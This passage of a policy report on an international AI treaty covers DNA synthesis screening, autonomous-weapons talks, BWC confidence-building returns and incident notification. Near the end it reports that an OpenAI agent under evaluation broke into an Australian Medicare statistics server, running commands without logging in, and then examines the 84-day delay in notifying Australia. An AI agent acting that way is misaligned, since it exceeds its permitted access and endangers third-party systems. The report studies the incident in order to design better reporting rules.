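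The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with only private customers can skip screening, save the cost and win business from more careful competitors. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, says this is why suppliers like his want a law. A bill in the US Senate would cover the whole industry, with civil penalties of up to $750,000 for companies, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting compulsory screening, as FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports. Compulsory screening would put most of the cost on DNA suppliers rather than AI companies, though several large suppliers have endorsed the bill.

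The UK government has published *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026), an American campaign group.

Even compulsory screening would have gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, quotes biosecurity researchers who point out that a buyer could divide an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. They also note that the American policy leaves older benchtop machines in use, and that scientists can alter a pathogen without ordering any long stretch of DNA. Most screening software looks for similarity to known threats, but an AI model may be able to redesign a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar and still does the same harm. To catch such sequences, screening software would have to predict what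 a sequence does, probably with biological AI models.

Screening sales of synthetic DNA still looks like the best place for a protocol to start. Like checks on buyers of chemical ingredients, it works whichever AI model the buyer used, and most legitimate customers would hardly notice it. It also needs a treaty more than the other controls do, because DNA is easy to post across borders and suppliers in one careless country can sell to buyers in all the others. Parties could agree to import synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030 that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% of them recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if both targets were met, a determined buyer could still find a supplier that screens poorly or not at all.

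### Oversight of laboratories

Laboratories, their parent institutions and their funders would carry the last of these duties. The United States adopted a policy on high-risk life sciences research in July 2026. According to the director of the National Institutes of Health, quoted in Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy treats some research as too risky to pursue, including dangerous gain-of-function work, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. It also expects the whole biomedical field to assess its risks and holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for reporting them.

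Such oversight catches careless scientists better than hostile ones, since an attacker would not submit a plan for review. It can also fail at respectable institutions. A university that depends on a project's grant has a reason to judge the risk low, and the biosafety officers who would review AI-assisted work must now also enforce the DNA policy. A state's own weapons programme is even harder to oversee, because the government would be overseeing itself. The BWC has no verification system, although the United States proposed an AI-based one in 2025.

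### Which models the rules should cover

A protocol would have to define the models to which developers' duties apply. Suppose a company builds a protein-design model for influenza vaccines. The model has one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, and the company trains it on 300 billion amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each unit of training data:

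6 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 1.8 × 10²¹ operations

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The vaccine model's total is less than a five-thousandth of that, and the model is probably too specialised to count as general-purpose. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in January 2025, set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but the vaccine model's total is less than a fiftieth of even that. Computing power is easy to calculate before training starts, but in biology it is a poor measure of danger, because a fairly small model with the right data can be very capable.

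A rule based on the type of data would cover any model trained mainly on biological sequences. This would include the vaccine model, but also a model that designs enzymes for washing powder. It would exclude chatbots, which learn mostly from ordinary text, even though the uplift studies above tested chatbots. Negotiators could narrow the rule to data on viruses that infect people. That would exempt the enzyme company but concentrate the burden on vaccine makers, such as the influenza company, which needs data on influenza proteins for its work.

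The remaining option is to measure what a model can do. Evaluators might test whether it can predict changes that would let a virus escape immunity. The vaccine model would probably do well on this test, because predicting escape is part of keeping a vaccine effective. The rule would therefore cover the model.

| Definition | Influenza vaccine model | Washing-powder enzyme model | Large general chatbot |
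|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ training operations | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Trained mainly on biological sequences | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Measured dangerous capability | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Depends on its test results |

Of the three, measured capability is the closest to what people are worried about but the hardest to apply. A developer can measure a model's capability only after the model exists. The gap between Zhang's and Hong's results shows how badly a computer test can predict what happens in a laboratory. For some capabilities, a conclusive test would mean making the dangerous organism, which nobody should do.

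The best rule would probably use easily checked measures, such as training data and computing power, to decide which developers must test their models, and then set their duties according to the results. The influenza company would notify its national regulator that it was training on human viruses and then run a standard evaluation. If the model reached the threshold, the company could still use it and sell access, but it would have to guard the weights and check its customers. Large chatbots would go through the same process because of their computing power, while the enzyme company would only have to file a short form. Candace S.Y. similarly argues that responsibilities should be proportional to a model's capability.

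### Access to biotechnology and Article X

Many governments would worry more about losing access to AI tools and DNA than about AI-designed pathogens. A country without a leading AI company or a large DNA supplier would depend on foreign firms, under foreign rules, for what its vaccine makers need.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American conditions for market access to spread screening worldwide through economic incentives rather than multilateral diplomacy. That may be the quickest route, but most countries would then follow rules they had no part in writing. Access to AI models raises a similar concern. Google DeepMind plans to give Britain's new lab "trusted access" to its most advanced models, and a public vaccine institute in Dakar might reasonably ask who decides whether it can have the same access.

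These governments could appeal to Article X of the BWC. Besides the promise of exchange for peaceful purposes, it commits parties to implement the convention "in a manner designed to avoid hampering the economic or technological development" of other parties. A licence that a country's scientists can never get would arguably break that commitment.

Article X covers "peaceful purposes", so it does not entitle anyone to help with a weapon, and Article III forbids parties to give such help to anyone. A state can meet both obligations only if someone checks what customers intend to do, so such checks are compatible with Article X. Refusing customers because of their nationality is much harder to defend. The protocol could therefore apply the same criteria to users in every party, set a deadline for decisions, require written reasons for a refusal and allow an appeal to a body outside the supplier's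 country. The institute in Dakar could use the influenza model on the developer's servers without holding the weights.

This reply is convincing only if the access is real. Article X does not specify what anyone must provide, and private companies have no duties under it. Governments that have heard general promises of cooperation since 1972 may offer little in return for another. BWC parties have at least taken up international cooperation and compliance together. The working group they set up in 2022 was to make recommendations on both, according to EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*.

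Funding would probably do more than treaty wording to bring developing countries into a biotechnology protocol. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed on a fund to cover developing countries' compliance costs, and China and India joined soon afterwards. A similar fund for biotechnology could pay for screening software, biosafety staff and access to approved AI models, starting on the day the controls take effect.

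## Rules for AI in warfare

Most military AI has nothing to do with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so only a protocol on warfare would cover it. Its negotiators could build on more than ten years of talks between states on autonomous weapons under the CCW. In September 2026, the states' experts agreed on a description of these weapons and an outline of possible rules. They did not agree that the rules should be binding, and the outline leaves out much of what armies already do with AI.

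### Which systems the talks cover

Anews explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon system may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. Some of these weapons don't use AI at all. Many military drones are not autonomous, because a pilot steers them remotely and decides when to fire.

A decision-support system such as The Gospel only proposes attacks, and whoever accepts a proposal has to carry it out with a separate weapon. In an AI-run cyber operation, software searches an enemy's computers for weaknesses and exploits them, choosing at least some of the steps itself. It might copy files or cut off a city's electricity.

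The CCW talks cover only autonomous weapons, and officially only "lethal" ones. The expert group's working draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described such a weapon as a combined set of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target by itself. A program that proposes attacks is outside this description as long as an officer has to order them. Cyber operations are probably outside it too, since the CCW is about conventional weapons and states don't agree on whether computer code can be a weapon. Separate UN talks on computer network security have produced voluntary norms for states, but no binding rules on AI-run operations.

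### The two-tier approach

Under the two-tier approach, states would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully or keep under adequate human control, and would allow the rest with limits. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) describes an early version, in which the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) wanted states to limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations.

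A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance whether its attacks will be lawful. That judgement is fairly reliable if the weapon can attack only tanks, in an area that scouts have just surveyed, for the next half hour. If the weapon can operate for a week across a whole province, the judgement is close to a guess. Supervision helps if the situation changes after launch, provided that someone is watching, the radio link works and the weapon can still turn back.

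Governments disagree about which weapons belong in the banned tier. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the November conference, told reporters that the coming work would clarify "which weapons can be prohibited under international humanitarian law", according to Yeni Şafak. If the ban covers only weapons that are already unlawful, states give up very little by accepting it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for humanitarian law, wants to go further. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

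Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC illustrates the reason for this limit with a civilian bus that temporarily carries troops. The bus becomes a lawful target, but it may be back on its ordinary route by the time the weapon strikes. Earlier drafts contained this limit, but the July 2026 draft did not.

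### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the contents a week later at a preparatory meeting. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes an automatic transcript of that meeting.

The report begins with a working description of lethal autonomous weapons. According to another UN transcript, In den Bosch explained on 4 September that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of its main function or its designers' intentions. A manufacturer therefore could not escape the rules by calling an armed drone a surveillance aircraft.

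The legal rules follow the description. The experts affirmed that humanitarian law applies and that complying with it requires human control and judgement, and they included restrictions on systems that cannot comply. They also listed measures to reduce risks at each stage of a weapon's life, so that people can understand how it will be used and what effects to expect. Other paragraphs cover national legal reviews, responsibility and accountability.

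"Control" has a looser meaning here than many readers would expect. Italy noted that people may exercise it directly or indirectly. Türkiye stated for the record that it does not require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use. Under this reading, an officer who sets the limits before launch and does not supervise the weapon afterward might still be exercising control.

The final text is weaker than the drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes that removed:

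- references to the design and development of the weapons;
- the terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability;
- ethical considerations;
- international law other than humanitarian law, which would have included human rights law.

The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from two days before the talks ended, records how the chair removed a whole paragraph because of a dispute over one verb. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already had. Austria said that the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

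The loss of another safeguard is more worrying. In comments on the draft, Human Rights Watch (2026) supported a measure to let only humans change a weapon's targets and mission parameters. After the adoption, France listed limits on a system's ability to modify its own mission parameters among the elements still missing. A weapon that can widen its own search area can undo the limits its commander set, so negotiators should restore this safeguard first.

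### A drone that searches for radars

Suppose an army sends a drone to destroy an enemy's air defence radars. The drone circles over an area, picks up radar signals, compares them with a library of known signals and dives at a radar whose signal matches. Armies have had weapons like this for decades.

The September description covers the drone. The chair explained that a weapon falls within the description if it receives a class of targets and itself determines which of them to attack. The drone would apparently fall outside the description if officers had identified one particular radar formation and the drone could attack only that formation.

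A ban on weapons that nobody can use lawfully would probably not affect the drone, since military radars are clear military objectives and many have distinctive signals. The limits on its use matter more. The signal library has to exclude civilian airport radars. The search area has to be small enough, and the flight time short enough, for the commander to know what else is there, because the drone can detect a radar but not a field hospital set up beside it. A survey of the area made at noon is still useful for an attack at two o'clock but may be badly out of date by midnight.

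The same limits would be much less effective for a drone that looked for people with rifles, because a camera cannot reliably distinguish a fighter from a farmer with a gun, or from a fighter about to surrender. A signal library can distinguish two types of radar fairly well. The ICRC's proposed ban would cover this rifle-seeking drone and leave the radar drone legal.

### An officer with 20 seconds

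Suppose a program combines phone records and drone images to propose buildings for attack. An officer approves each proposal after looking at it for 20 seconds, and a pilot later bombs the building. At that rate the officer approves 180 proposals an hour. If 5% are wrong, nine are mistakes. Checking each proposal properly might take ten minutes, or 30 hours for all 180, so the officer mostly has to trust the program.

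The September description does not cover this program, because a human orders every attack and another human drops the bomb. It would cover an armed drone that ran the same software and could fire by itself, even if the army had set the drone to wait for approval, because the description depends on what the weapon can do. An army could therefore stay outside the rules by keeping the program and the weapon separate.

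Article 57 of Additional Protocol I still applies to the officer. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. But it sets no minimum time or standard of evidence, so an officer with 180 proposals an hour can argue that nothing more was feasible, even though the army chose that pace.

Simply extending the drone's rules to the program would not help much:

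| Possible rule | Radar-searching drone | Program that proposes targets | AI-run cyber operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Probably permits the drone if tests go well | Misses the program, because the bomb's effects are well known | Could ban code that spreads uncontrollably, if code counts as a weapon |
| Limits on area and duration | Keep attacks close to what the commander checked | Hardly matter, since each strike is a separate order | Would have to name networks and an end date |
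| A human can stop the attack | Works while the radio link lasts | Already met, because the officer can refuse | May fail once copies have spread |
| Minimum evidence for each approval | Little use after launch | Deals with the main problem | Useful only where the software waits for approval |

A protocol that covered decision-support systems would need rules for how officers decide whether to approve a proposed strike. Officers should see the evidence behind each proposal and compare it with a source that the program did not use. An army could cap the number of approvals per officer per hour, and record how often officers reject proposals and how often strikes turn out to be mistakes. A minimum review time alone would be easy to evade, because an officer could let the time pass without examining the evidence.

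### Cyber operations

Cyber operations need a different kind of boundary, because code can spread beyond its intended targets. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from an attack on Ukraine to companies around the world, disrupting the shipping firm Maersk for weeks. Western governments blamed Russia's military for the attack. NotPetya did not use AI, and software that chose its own route through a network might be even harder for its operators to predict.

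The two-tier approach could be adapted to cyber operations. States would ban attack software that spreads by itself and cannot be stopped by its operators, and limit other operations to named networks and a fixed period. But humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, and much hostile activity on computer networks happens in peacetime. Lawyers also disagree about whether an operation that only deletes data is an "attack". A warfare protocol would have to settle that question or leave cyber operations to another agreement, and the second option looks more realistic for now.

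### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the September preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to AI-enabled weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It wants each state to choose its own form of human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war. This is plausible, since a drone that reliably hits a radar may kill fewer civilians than artillery fired at the whole hillside. Another argument for relying on existing law is that general rules stay relevant as technology changes, whereas a rule about today's software might be obsolete before it enters into force.

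On the other side, Austria warned that without more legal clarity there would be "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Humanitarian law requires feasible precautions but does not specify how reliable targeting software must be, or how long a commander may let a weapon search for targets. Two armies applying the law in good faith could set different limits on search time, with one allowing an hour and the other a week.

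States are also not all bound by the same existing law. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, accepted the word "must" in the September text only as a reference to duties it already has.

The American position partly supports the case for specific rules. The United States told the preparatory meeting that experts still needed to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons, and that this would almost certainly take several years. If so, the existing rules do not yet give engineers enough guidance. The United States can reply that guidance need not be binding, which is where it really disagrees with supporters of a treaty.

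The CCW's history supports the case for specific rules. States banned blinding lasers in 1995 even though general law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and the new protocol meant they did not have to argue about each laser. Existing law is good enough to condemn an army that knowingly sends an autonomous drone to attack a hospital, but it is much weaker at stopping an army from buying a drone that cannot recognise hospitals.

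### Reviewing a weapon that changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires national reviews in which government lawyers ask whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. For the radar drone, they would look at its intended use, signal library and test results, and might approve it only for areas without civilian radars. States often carry out these reviews when they buy a weapon. A research briefing listed by UNODA (2026) points out that decisions made at this stage also determine how people and machines will work together.

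A review can show that one version of a weapon performed well under certain conditions. Even that evidence has limits. If the drone makes no mistake in 300 realistic trials, its true error rate might still be about 1%, because a drone with that rate would pass all 300 trials about one time in 20:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Suppose the enemy then changes its radar signals and engineers retrain the drone's software to recognise the new ones. The 300 trials tested software that the army no longer uses. The new version may be better at finding the enemy's radars but worse at ignoring an airport's. If a drone learned during its missions, its test results would continuously go out of date, and no lawyer could review each change. The results can also go out of date when the software stays the same, for example if a nearby airport installs a radar whose signal resembles a military one.

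The September report does not settle when and how states should review modified systems. The United States said that the group had run out of time to agree on this, and France also listed the question as open. A protocol could require a new review whenever an army changes the targets, the sensors, the model's weights or the conditions of use. Minor updates might need only a repeat of the old trials plus some new ones. Weapons that can learn during missions should have their weights frozen before launch. Armies at war would find these steps slow, and some would probably skip them.

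The protocol would also have to name decision-support systems, since Article 36 may not cover them.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Before the conference, seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted a protocol within a year, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The United States had proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

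The conference, which had to reach consensus, began on 16 November and ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has a new two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument on how states apply humanitarian law to these weapons, along with other possible measures. The group is due to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be binding.

The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. At the preparatory meeting, the United States asked for more sessions, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how armies apply the law, while Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Russia also fought over procedure, which Excélsior explains as an attempt to stop the European Union from condemning the war in Ukraine at the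 conference.

China's position is less clear. It told the preparatory meeting that it supported developing rules for new technologies within the CCW and asked for a mandate everyone could accept. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", a position she considers deliberately ambiguous. China has not specified those conditions, so this position commits it to very little.

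Support for a treaty grew quickly in 2026. More than 40 states backed negotiations at the start of the experts' March session and more than 70 by the end of that week, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. By September there were 76, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 supporters of a treaty at the November conference. Ukraine, which has extensive recent experience of drone warfare, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

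Treaty supporters want different things. Austria argued that another mandate for discussion would solve nothing. Switzerland also wants a binding instrument but would accept a mix of legal and political commitments. France was ready to take whatever mandate could win consensus. The ICRC regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity and still seeks a binding ban on unpredictable and anti-personnel autonomous weapons, with restrictions on the rest.

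The figure of 163 supporters comes from a UN vote on 29 October 2026. Excélsior reports that 163 countries voted for a resolution urging negotiations on autonomous weapons, five voted against (the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus) and nine abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. It calls this a General Assembly vote, but according to Anews, the ICRC said it took place in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee. All UN members can vote there, and the full Assembly then votes separately, normally in December.

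The 163 governments that backed the resolution did not necessarily endorse a binding treaty. The ICRC describes it as a call "to negotiate an instrument", and an instrument can be non-binding. The count of 95 or more is a better measure of support for a treaty. The five opponents include several of the states whose weapons a treaty would most need to cover.

### Political declarations and the REAIM summits

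The American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is much broader than the CCW talks, covering decision-support systems as well as weapons. It also asks states to monitor systems that keep learning, so that updates do not weaken their safety features. A state that endorsed it would have been committed, politically but not legally, to taking some care over the program with the 20-second approvals.

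The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, take a similarly broad view. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023, and about 60 states endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" at the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final document, which called for human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training. The United States had supported the Seoul text but did not endorse the A Coruña document, and China endorsed neither.

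## Declarations, reports and incident notices

A state that accepted rules on AI in nuclear command, biotechnology and warfare could not easily find out how the other parties were applying them, because much of the software runs on closed military networks or company servers. Transparency duties address this problem by specifying who must report what to whom, how often, and whether the public can see the reports.

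A declaration is a formal statement of the facilities, activities or systems that a treaty covers. If the treaty requires declarations, a false one is itself a violation. Under a confidence-building measure, states exchange information to reduce suspicion, but nobody checks whether it is true. The BWC has only confidence-building measures, in the form of annual returns. These returns are the main precedent for an AI treaty, because most work in biology is peaceful and outsiders cannot easily tell which work is not.

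### Forty years of biological returns

The BWC's parties agreed on the returns in 1986 to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Each return is due on 15 April and covers the previous calendar year. It has a short cover sheet, on which a state can mark that it has nothing to declare, and six forms:

- **Form A:** high-containment laboratories and national biodefence programmes;
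- **Form B:** unusual outbreaks of disease;
- **Form C:** policy on publishing research;
- **Form E:** laws and regulations;
- **Form F:** past offensive and defensive weapons programmes;
- **Form G:** vaccine factories.

The parties last changed the forms substantially in 1991, although they dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists, in 2011. The forms therefore have no question about AI, and a laboratory that designs viruses with software reports the same things as one that does not.

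More states now send in returns than before. The head of the BWC's small support unit told a meeting in August 2025 that the unit had received a record 113 returns in 2024 and 102 so far in 2025, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Measures on confidence-building and transparency* (2025). The BWC has 189 parties, so about two-fifths sent nothing in 2024. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, count 60 parties that had reported every year since 2020, 76 that had reported in some of those years and 53 that had not reported in any, including 35 that had never sent a return.

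Each state chooses whether to make its return public. About 35% of those submitting in 2025 did so, or roughly 36 states, fewer than one party in five. Only governments can read the other returns, and most apparently don't. When the support unit polled about 60 officials at a workshop for national contact points, 59% said they never or hardly ever looked at another country's return, and only 7% said they looked regularly.

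Returns prove little, even when somebody reads them. Russia told the August 2025 meeting that it had taken part every year since the exchange began in 1987. But in the early years the Soviet Union was running a vast secret biological weapons programme, which its returns did not disclose and Moscow admitted only in 1992. The support unit's head stressed that the returns are no substitute for verification and were not designed for judging compliance. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) notes that they also lack the detail needed for this. *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, doubts whether the entries are complete and accurate, and points out that hardly anyone analyses them.

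The returns are still worth having, because mistaken suspicion is common. Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif's introduction to the essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, cites a study of 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915, 18 of which probably never had a programme. A wrongly suspected country benefits from having described its laboratories before anyone accused it. Compiling a return also makes a country's health and defence ministries learn about each other's work, which they may not otherwise discuss.

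Updating the forms has proved political. Russia wants a new form on military biological work that states carry out in other countries, which would mostly concern the United States. In February 2026 negotiators could not agree whether to list such proposals, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They provisionally agreed on a text on the returns in August, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), but the text depends on agreement on the whole package at a session scheduled for 7 to 11 December. An AI treaty could not wait 35 years to revise its questions, so its conference should be able to change the forms by majority vote, at least where the change only updates technical terms.

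### What the mine treaties require

Article 7 of the 1997 Mine Ban Convention requires each party to report to the UN Secretary-General within 180 days of the treaty taking effect for it, and then every year by 30 April. The report must give the types and numbers of mines in the party's stockpile, the location of mined areas, the mines kept for training, and the party's progress in destroying the others. The Secretary-General sends the report to all parties.

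Parties to the CCW's Amended Protocol II must also report every year, but they disclose much less. They describe how they have informed their troops about the rules, what they have done about mine clearance, which laws they have passed and how they meet the protocol's technical requirements. They don't have to disclose how many mines they own.

Parties to the Mine Ban Convention have given up the weapon, so an inventory reveals little that they still need to hide. Members of the CCW protocol may still plan to use their mines, which gives them more reason for secrecy. An army that keeps its autonomous weapons has the same reason, and will probably agree to describe its procedures long before it agrees to list its systems.

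Making a report compulsory does not guarantee that states will send it. The Arms Trade Treaty requires annual reports on arms imports and exports. In August 2026 its secretariat put the reporting rate for 2025 at 61% of the 115 states due to report (Nijs, 2026, *Status of Reporting*). The rate was about the same in 2024 for the BWC's returns, which no party has a legal duty to send.

### What an AI declaration could contain

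A nuclear-armed party would mark, on a fixed list of nuclear command and control functions, those from which it excludes AI. The list might include authorising a launch, transmitting the order, choosing targets, changing alert levels and deciding whether a warning is real. It has to be fixed in advance, because a government that could choose which functions to list would probably mention only the launch decision. The party would also report any changes since the previous year and describe how its officers confirm an AI warning.

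Such a government would refuse to name its software, list the sensors that feed it or admit how often it has been wrong, because an enemy could use this information to deceive the system. It might also leave parts of the list blank. If it left only the entry for judging warnings blank, its rivals would conclude that it uses AI for that. The United States would lose little secrecy this way, because the commander of its nuclear forces has already told Congress that AI is integral to their work.

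In biotechnology, the national regulator would declare the AI models that reach the treaty's threshold for dangerous capability. Each entry would give the developer, the version, the broad type of pathogen data used in training, the test results and the organisations that hold the weights. A separate list would give the location, containment level and any military funding of laboratories that use these models in work on dangerous pathogens. Many of these laboratories already appear in Form A of the BWC returns, so states could reuse those entries and add a question about AI.

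A defence laboratory would not want to declare which toxin it was designing an antidote for, because that could reveal to an enemy which toxin the country's soldiers cannot yet survive. Companies would reasonably object to publishing failed safety tests, because a public list of the models that are best at designing viruses, and of everyone who holds a copy, would be very useful to anyone who wanted to steal one.

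A state would declare how it reviews autonomous weapons. It would name the office that conducts its legal reviews and specify whether the reviews cover targeting software, what tests the reviewers require, whether the reviewers can stop a purchase, and which software changes trigger a new review. It would also report how many reviews it had completed and how many had ended in refusal or conditions. If a large army reported 40 reviews with no refusals or conditions, other parties would have good reason to ask how strict the reviews were.

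An army with a drone that searches for radars could declare that it repeats the drone's trials whenever engineers retrain the software. It would refuse to disclose the drone's library of radar signals or how long the drone can search. An enemy with this information could alter its signals, or switch off its radars until the drone ran out of fuel.

Under the BWC, a state makes one choice about publicity for its whole return. An AI treaty could instead decide item by item who receives what:

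| Field | Published | Other parties only | Secretariat only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command and control | Functions from which the state excludes AI; the responsible office | How officers confirm an AI warning; changes since last year | Nothing |
| Biotechnology | Number of covered models; national rules; the regulator's contact details | Names of developers and models; laboratories, their locations and any military funding | Detailed test results; holders of weights |
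| Autonomous weapons | Review procedure; changes that trigger a new review | Number of reviews and their outcomes | Summaries of the test methods |

The nuclear entry under "secretariat only" is empty because no nuclear power is likely to give an international office secrets it keeps from its rivals. Companies have more reason to accept a confidential channel, since they worry mainly about competitors and thieves. But the secretariat would need staff who can tell whether a test result is plausible and compare it with the previous year's, or the reports would be as neglected as the BWC's returns.

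### What should trigger an incident notice

An annual declaration is too slow for reporting an incident. The Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 until two days later, after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. Five months later, states adopted a convention on nuclear accidents that could spread significant radiation across borders. It requires parties to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and any countries that may be affected "forthwith" after such an accident, and to keep contact points available at all times. Parties may choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

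Public health rules set more exact deadlines. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a government has 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent event. If the event may be an international emergency, the government must notify the organisation within another 24 hours.

An AI treaty would need its own list of triggers, and reasonable candidates are:

- someone steals or leaks the weights of a declared model;
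- a declared model, or an agent built on one, breaks into a system that its operator had no permission to enter;
- a model's safeguards fail and a user obtains dangerous help with a pathogen or toxic chemical;
- an autonomous weapon attacks outside the area, period or class of targets that its commander set;
- AI in nuclear command and control produces a false warning that reaches senior commanders.

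Governments would resist reporting military incidents to every party. A notice that a drone attacked the wrong target reveals a weakness and may be used as evidence in a claim for damages. A false nuclear warning is better reported over a direct line between rivals, such as the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026.

For the other incidents, the deadline should run from discovery, since nobody can report an incident before they know about it. A developer might have 72 hours to send a brief first notice and 30 days to send a full report. It would send the first notice to its own government and the affected state at the same time, with a copy to the secretariat. The public should usually hear only after the affected organisation has fixed the weakness.

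### An OpenAI agent in an Australian portal

In an internal evaluation in June 2026, OpenAI asked an AI agent to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the site's server without logging in, read program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

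OpenAI discovered this only in a later review of billions of agent runs, and its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address where the public can report security problems. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the website, checked that inbox once a day, and its staff saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

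The Australian government counted 84 days between the agent's first access and OpenAI's email, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts".

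A 72-hour deadline would have required a notice by about 15 August, nearly four weeks before the email. During those weeks, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it. The need to establish the facts would not have excused the delay, since a first notice can be short and provisional. But a deadline that ran from discovery would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed. To shorten that period, the treaty would have to require developers to monitor what their agents do and review the records promptly.

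Better arrangements for receiving notices would have helped too. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, acknowledged that the inbox also attracted hoaxes. A treaty could give each government a staffed contact point and a way to confirm who sent a message, so that an urgent notice would not sit among hoaxes until the daily check. It could also require the contact point to alert the national cyber security authorities the same day.

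The treaty might not have applied, because the agent was looking up health spending, which is unrelated to weapons, biotechnology or war. If the notification duty were in three separate protocols, each limited to its own field, probably none would have covered the incident. A notification duty in the main treaty would cover it if the duty applied to break-ins by any declared model, whatever the model was doing. An internal research model might still not be covered if developers had to declare models only on release, so they should have to declare a model once testing shows that it has reached the threshold.

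The deadline would also have bound OpenAI only through American law. If the company had to notify only Washington, Australia would depend on American officials to pass the notice on. Notifying both governments at once would avoid this. Six days after the email, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models. According to Tom's Hardware, incidents that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track", with a first public notice "as soon as possible". This lets the company decide how soon is possible, which is the main reason for a fixed deadline.

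### Honest states and small states

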